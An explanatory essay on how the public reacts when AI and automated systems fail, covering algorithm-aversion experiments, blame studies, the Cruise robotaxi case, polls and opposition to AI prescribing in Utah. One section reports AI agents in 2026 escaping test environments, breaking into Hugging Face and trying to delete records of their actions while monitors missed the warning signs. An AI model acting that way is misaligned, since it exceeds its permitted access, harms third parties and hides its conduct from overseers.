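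Expected deaths explained these judgements poorly. In one comparison of 30 activities and technologies, members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power as the riskiest, while experts put it 20th. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant killed nobody at the time, but it led to stricter regulation and stronger opposition to nuclear power. Slovic argued that people treat an accident as a signal. They learn little about trains from a train crash, but a small accident with an unfamiliar technology may suggest that worse ones are coming.

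AI agents are new and hard to understand, so they should rate high on the second factor. Their dread rating probably depends on the use. An insulin pump mainly endangers the wearer, who chose it and benefits from it, while a driverless car also endangers pedestrians who had no say in its use. But Slovic's ratings measure attitudes to whole classes of hazard at a single point in time, and they don't show how much a single failure changes anyone's mind.

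### Losing confidence after an error

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, tested that directly in five studies with 2,367 participants. In the first study, people acted as university admissions officers and predicted how well business students would do. Some first watched a statistical model make 15 forecasts and saw the true results. Others made their own forecasts, did both or did neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine a cash bonus.

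People who had seen the model's forecasts, including its errors, were less likely to choose it. Their confidence in it averaged 2.5 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.0 among people who had skipped the first stage. Seeing their own errors did not significantly lower their confidence in themselves, even though those errors were larger than the model's. Across the five studies, 83% of the people who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better, but they still tended to bet on the human. In the first study, the model's forecasts would have earned people $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 from their own.

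The effect also appeared when people chose between the model and a stranger, so pride in one's own forecasts can't be the whole explanation. It was weaker in one study of airline passenger numbers, and not statistically significant among people who had seen the model perform better. A repeat with 1,036 people found the effect in that group.

The business-school model was also not very good, missing a student's true rank by an average of 23 places out of 100, though the participants did worse. *Understanding Algorithm Aversion*, a later series of experiments, reports that the aversion disappears as the AI's error gets smaller. People may therefore keep using a pump that is nearly always right after an occasional mistake, even if the same mistake would make them abandon a mediocre forecaster. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2020) reports that people will also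 use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly.

Newer experiments suggest that people do not always give up on AI quickly. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people answered 30 reasoning questions, then discussed five of them with an adviser and reconsidered their answers. For some, the adviser was a language model that always argued for the right answer, and for others, one that always argued for the wrong answer. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, the helpful model persuaded them 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. Without that feedback, the helpful model persuaded them 38% of the time and the unhelpful one 48%.

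In another of the experiments, people followed a language model's advice 83% of the time and a human's 65%. Trust in the model started high and fell only when people saw evidence of errors. This fits Dietvorst and colleagues' finding that visible errors reduce trust, but the loss of trust is less clearly a bias here, because nobody should rely on an adviser that is always wrong. It also shows how much backlash depends on people seeing the error. AXA Rosenberg's clients couldn't see the error in its model for nearly three years, so they had no reason to lose faith in the model itself.

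People can also reject good AI advice without having seen a failure. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared West Point cadets with the general public. In both groups, rejecting correct AI advice was much more common than accepting incorrect advice, at about 45% in one group and 44% in the other. Some of these rejections may reflect people's confidence in their own answers rather than dislike of AI.

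### From one system to all of them

All of this concerns trust in the system that made the error, but a backlash against the technology requires people to hold one system's mistake against others. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) tested this in 13 studies with 3,724 participants. In one, people read a news story about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose weekly hours of home care fell from 56 to 32. Half read that an algorithm had made the decision, and half that a person had. They then rated how likely another algorithm, or another person, in Kentucky was to make wrong calculations.

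| What people read or judged | Algorithm | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Disability benefits, ordinary sample | 5.3 | 4.8 |
| Social security benefits, national US sample | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| Benefit fraud, people in technology | 5.3 | 4.8 |
| Unemployment benefits | 5.3 | 4.4 |
| The same, after reading that states' systems differ | 4.6 | 4.5 |

The ratings run from 1 (unlikely to fail) to 7 (likely). In the first three studies, the gap between the two versions was modest, at about 0.35 standard deviations. With one randomly chosen reader of each version, the reader of the algorithm story would give the higher rating about 60% of the time.

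The likely reason is that people think algorithms resemble one another more than humans do. The gap nearly vanished when participants were told that different contractors had built the states' systems and that the systems had little in common. Knowing more about AI made no difference. In a separate study, people generalised more from one algorithm to another than from one brand to another, which suggests that a company can't protect itself just by having a different name from the company whose algorithm failed.

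Human oversight removed the effect as well. After reading about an algorithm's failure, people rated a second algorithm's chance of error at 5.4 if it decided alone, but 4.3 if it assisted a person who made the final decision. Utah's promise that a doctor approves every renewal may reassure the public as well as protect patients. But the participants had no evidence that the person would catch errors. A reviewer who approves without checking might reassure people just as much, so public confidence is a poor measure of whether the oversight works.

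Longoni and colleagues also found that after a failure in child-abuse monitoring, people's trust in a different police department averaged 2.5 out of 7 if it used an algorithm and 4.0 if it used a person. Everyone in the main comparisons had read about a failure, so some of the gap may come from an existing dislike of algorithms in such work. The studies also measured opinions minutes after people read a story, so they do not show whether those opinions would last long enough to sustain a backlash.

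The researchers regard generalising from one system's failure to other systems as largely unjustified, because government agencies buy or build their systems separately. It is more reasonable with language-model agents. If two companies build their agents on the same model, a flaw in one agent is evidence about the other.

### How people divide the blame

When a person and a machine share control, the person may take much of the blame. Awad et al. (2020) described imaginary crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a second driver who could take over, and either could be a person or a machine. Participants scored each driver's responsibility from 0 to 100.

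When only one driver made an error, that driver got most of the blame, whether human or machine. When both made errors, people blamed the machine less than the human. They also blamed a machine less when it drove with a human backup (a score of about 60) than when it was the only driver (76). The researchers concluded that the public might react too weakly to faults in partly automated cars, and that juries might not hold manufacturers liable.

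That conclusion depends on a gap that shrank as the tests became more realistic. In the first two studies, people blamed the human about 17 points more than the machine on a 100-point scale. The gap was 11 points in a study that used realistic news articles, and 2.6 points in a repeat of that study with a representative sample of 2,000 Americans. People still blamed the human more, but a 2.6-point difference is a weak basis for predicting what juries will do.

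A later study, *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, found the same tendency in a case where it is harder to defend. People mainly blamed the driver, even though they recognised that automation had made the driver less able to avoid the crash. Surgeons who used the TruDi navigation system could be blamed in the same way, because patients see the surgeon and not the software.

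The first pedestrian death caused by a self-driving test car fits this pattern. In March 2018 an Uber car in Arizona hit Elaine Herzberg while its backup driver was not watching the road. Prosecutors decided against charging Uber, and the backup driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment, but Arizona had suspended the company's testing within days of the crash. AAA, the US motoring association, found that the share of drivers afraid to ride in a self-driving car rose from 63% in late 2017 to 73% in April 2018.

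When an autonomous agent fails, there is no human operator to share the blame. Companies therefore have two reputational reasons to keep a person nominally in charge. People are less likely to generalise from other systems' failures to the company's own, and if the company's system does fail, some of the blame shifts to that person.

### Cruise in San Francisco

The best-documented backlash against an autonomous agent involved driverless taxis rather than a system in medicine or finance. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), ran the taxis in San Francisco. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her. The human driver fled. Cruise says its car could not have avoided the collision.

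The car's response to the collision was a reliability failure. It stopped, but its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over to clear the road. That can be sensible after a minor side impact, but the woman was under the car, which dragged her about 20 feet and severely injured her. An engineering review carried out for Cruise concluded that an attentive human driver would not have driven on without checking what had happened.

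Cruise employees met regulators the next day. According to Fortune (2024), the company at first told some of them only that the car had stopped after hitting the woman. Its staff knew about the dragging and planned to show it on video, but connection problems disrupted the video in some meetings, and nobody described what it should have shown. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) disputes part of this account, saying the video it saw ended before the dragging, according to Luu's summary of the investigation by Cruise's law firm, Quinn Emanuel.

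The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, 22 days after the collision. It said the cars were unsafe and the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise stopped driverless operations across the US two days later. Its chief executive resigned in November, and in December it cut about a quarter of its staff.

In January 2024, the law firm Quinn Emanuel found that the evidence did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead regulators, according to ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision*. The firm still harshly criticized Cruise's conduct and called the suspension "self-inflicted", as quoted in EV inFocus' news round-up *Norwegian battery materials firm seals GM deal*. At about the same time, IoT World Today reported that the US Justice Department was investigating. In November 2024, Cruise admitted to filing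 a false report to influence a federal investigation, which makes the law firm's earlier finding seem too lenient.

Cruise agreed to pay about $2.1 million in formal penalties, a small sum compared with the more than $10 billion GM had spent on Cruise by December 2024, when it stopped funding the robotaxi business. The penalties were $1.5 million to the federal road-safety regulator, a $500,000 criminal fine and $112,500 to California's utilities commission, which licenses taxi services. Cruise had first offered the commission a settlement in January 2024 (Cruise, 2024).

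GM said it gave up on Cruise because of the time and money needed to expand, and because of growing competition. The suspension probably contributed, because it made Cruise lose its market lead and months of income. But Cruise was losing large sums before the collision, and GM might have given up on it anyway.

### The injury and the missing disclosure

Regulators knew on 3 October that a Cruise car had hit someone and let the company keep operating, so the injury alone did not stop Cruise. But they may not have known about the dragging, which the car's own decision caused. When the DMV learned about the dragging, it also learned that Cruise had not clearly disclosed it, so the timing doesn't show how much each contributed to stopping Cruise.

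Arizona suspended Uber after a death without accusing it of hiding anything, which suggests that a serious enough injury can lead to a suspension by itself. Cruise's case was less serious in that a human driver had started the accident and the pedestrian survived. A prompt, complete account from Cruise might have led to a software recall and a shorter pause, though the DMV's safety objection would have remained.

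KQED reported that the suspension followed growing opposition to driverless cars in San Francisco and several recent crashes involving Cruise. Opposition therefore predated the collision, which gave critics their strongest example.

Experiments also suggest that distrust makes a hazard seem worse. In *Agency Communication, Community Outrage, and Perception of Risk*, Sandman, Miller and colleagues (1993) gave people invented news stories about a local hazard. In two of the experiments, people rated the risk higher when the story described a public meeting full of distrust and controversy, even though the risk information was the same. Poor disclosure could have increased fear of Cruise's cars in this way, in addition to any effect on the regulators.

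### Waymo's growth after the collision

People do not seem to have generalised strongly from Cruise to all driverless taxis. Cruise's main rival, Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, grew quickly. California's utilities commission let it expand into Los Angeles and more of the San Francisco area in March 2024, five months after the collision and over the objections of some local officials. Its paid rides rose from about 10,000 a week in May 2023 to more than 100,000 in August 2024 and 250,000 in April 2025.

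Part of that growth may have come from Cruise's customers. Waymo also reported far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. People in its cities could try the service or watch the cars every day, whereas participants in the experiments on algorithmic transference had only a news story on which to base their judgments.

Nor did the collision visibly change national opinion about self-driving cars. AAA asks each January whether drivers are afraid to ride in one:

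| January | Share afraid | Event in the previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 55% | |
| 2023 | 68% | |
| 2024 | 66% | Cruise collision |
| 2025 | 61% | GM stops funding Cruise |

The large rise in fear came before the Cruise collision, and fear fell slightly afterward. A national survey could miss a sharp change in one city, but these figures do not support the third step of the argument in this case.

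Waymo has also met opposition. A crowd burned one of its cars in San Francisco in February 2024. In October 2025, a Waymo car killed KitKat, a shop cat well known in the city's Mission District, and a city supervisor called for county voters to have a say over driverless cars. Neither event stopped the company's growth, but the second shows that public reaction can depend more on who the victim is than on injury statistics.

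### Opinion polls on AI

General unease about AI also rose in the US without following any one failure. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of adults more concerned than excited about AI's growing use in daily life rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023, and was 51% in 2024 and 50% in 2025. ChatGPT was released in late 2022, so the increase may reflect greater exposure to AI, or more news about it, rather than a reaction to harm.

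People are more wary of AI when it affects their own treatment than when it searches for financial crimes or helps develop medicines. In Pew's 2025 survey, 70% wanted AI to have at least a small role in searching for financial crimes, and 66% wanted the same for developing medicines. In a Pew survey of about 11,000 adults in December 2022, 60% said they would be uncomfortable if their doctor relied on AI to diagnose disease and recommend treatments. Yet more people expected AI to reduce medical mistakes (40%) than to increase them (27%), so their discomfort can't come only from a fear of errors, and a better safety record might not remove it.

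These polls predate most AI agents that act alone in medicine or finance, so they are weak evidence of opinion in late 2026. They also measure attitudes to AI in general, and a person who accepts software that flags a suspicious payment may not want it to move money on its own.

Customers' financial choices are a useful check on what they tell pollsters. Robinhood had more than 150,000 accounts for AI agents by September 2026, seven months after Lobstar Wilde's mistaken transfer became a widely shared joke. However, these customers are unusually keen on the technology, so their choices are weak evidence of what everyone else thinks.

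### Agents that broke out of their tests

In the summer of 2026, AI agents entered other companies' real systems during tests their developers had meant to keep contained. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and some tried to delete records of their actions. Anthropic and Meta had similar incidents. Anthropic's September assessment covered four cases in which its models were told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had left them connected to the internet.

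The reaction was mainly a demand for rules. In a PBS NewsHour interview by Brangham and Norris on 31 August, the AI researcher Gary Marcus called for industry standards that change with the technology, and for criminal liability if a company ignores them and causes harm. OpenAI's weak monitoring alarmed Marcus most. One agent had recorded that it was attacking a third party and that this was arguably unauthorised, but nobody acted on the warning.

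Marcus also criticised the technology, arguing that agents don't really understand an instruction such as "don't steal credentials". So the blame went both to one company's carelessness and to language-model agents in general. Blaming agents in general is easier to justify here than in the experiments on algorithmic transference, because several developers had suffered the same kind of failure.

An interview with one long-standing critic is evidence of what experts were asking for, but not of how the public felt. In these incidents, unlike the Cruise case, nobody was physically hurt, the victims were organisations, and most people would struggle to picture what had happened. Slovic's work would still predict concern out of proportion to the damage, because an agent that leaves its test environment looks like a sign of worse to come.

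### Opposition in Utah without a reported injury

Opposition can also come before any failure. Doctronic has reported no injuries from its prescription renewals in Utah, but the campaign group Public Citizen joined most of the state's medical licensing board in calling for their suspension. Public Citizen objected that there was little independent evidence of safety, that busy doctors might approve the AI's proposals without much thought, and that injured patients might not be able to find out who was responsible. It also wanted companies to stop using labels such as "AI doctor".

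In an Associated Press report reprinted by The Philadelphia Inquirer, Daniel Aaron, a law professor at the University of Utah, said that companies may profit from letting the technology get ahead of the evidence, but that in the long run they risk "compromising public trust and fueling backlash." On this view, caution now protects the technology as well as patients. An injury that might look like bad luck during a well-tested rollout would look like negligence if warnings had been ignored.

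Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute instead attributes the opposition to the economic fears of doctors and other health workers, and expects whoever goes first to take the criticism. If he is right, better safety data will not satisfy the opponents, because their real concern is economic.

Both could be partly right, since professions have often resisted competition. But Public Citizen, which doesn't sell prescriptions, made much the same objections. Its letter also included requests that would cost doctors nothing, such as records detailed enough to investigate an injury. The economic explanation therefore accounts for some of the opponents but doesn't answer most of their arguments.

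If Aaron is right, opposition should grow sharply after a serious injury and be milder where companies publish independent evidence first. If Meier is right, opposition should be strongest among the professions that stand to lose work, whether or not anyone has been injured. Utah's new pilots in acne care and physical therapy affect different professions, so they could provide some evidence.

### Failures that drew little opposition

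Many failures never become a public cause. The table compares several on the features most likely to matter.

| Case | Who was harmed | Had they chosen the system? | What the operator did | Reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin pump recalls | Wearers, with many reported serious injuries | Yes | Announced recalls, often with a fix | Little organised opposition |
| Knight Capital | Mainly the firm and its owners | Yes | Had no way to hide the loss | A fine for breaking trading rules |
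| AXA Rosenberg | Investors | Yes | Hid the error, later repaid them | Clients left the firm |
| Lobstar Wilde | Its owner | Yes | Explained the mistake | Mostly amusement |
| Binance | The exchange, after it repaid customers | Yes | Disclosed the theft and covered losses | Large withdrawals |
| Cruise | A pedestrian | No | Gave some regulators an incomplete account | Suspension |

Bodily harm is not enough to provoke a public backlash. Cruise's collision provoked one after a single serious injury, but the 2026 recall of Tandem's Mobi insulin pumps, which involved 1,248 reported serious injuries, did not. Pump wearers have good reason not to campaign against the technology, because it improves their blood glucose on average and the alternative is to dose by hand. They are also scattered, and most of the injuries happened at home with no witnesses or video.

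Consent separates Cruise from the other cases more clearly than any other factor in the table. An investor can leave a fund and a patient can ask for a different pump, but a pedestrian can't opt out of the cars on the street. A lack of consent may also explain why people who have never used Doctronic object to it, if they expect automated renewals to become the normal way to get a prescription.

Concealing their failures mainly hurt AXA Rosenberg and Cruise themselves. Investors kept putting money into funds run by computer models, and Waymo kept growing. Hiding a failure may direct blame at the firm rather than the technology, because it gives the public an obvious human wrongdoer. An honest company with a dangerous product could therefore do more harm to the technology as a whole than a dishonest company would.

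Compensation seems to help only if it comes early. Binance promised to cover its customers' losses within two days and stayed in business, though customers still made large withdrawals. AXA Rosenberg hid its error for months before repaying its clients in full, and many had already left by then. Cruise reportedly paid the injured woman between $8 million and $12 million, but the payment did not restore its permits.

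Six cases are too few to show which feature matters most, because five yes-or-no features can combine in 32 ways. In the Cruise case, bodily harm, lack of consent and incomplete disclosure occurred together. A survey experiment could vary the features one at a time, for example by describing the same pump failure with and without a cover-up.

The lack of a reaction may also be temporary. Britain's Post Office used an accounting system called Horizon that wrongly showed money missing from its branches. Horizon only kept the accounts, while people decided whether to prosecute. Courts convicted more than 900 branch managers, most of them while the Post Office insisted that the system was reliable. Journalists had been reporting the problem since 2009, but widespread anger came only in January 2024, after a television drama told the managers' stories. That May, Parliament passed a law to quash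 the convictions. The public was angry at the Post Office and Fujitsu, which supplied Horizon, rather than at accounting software in general.
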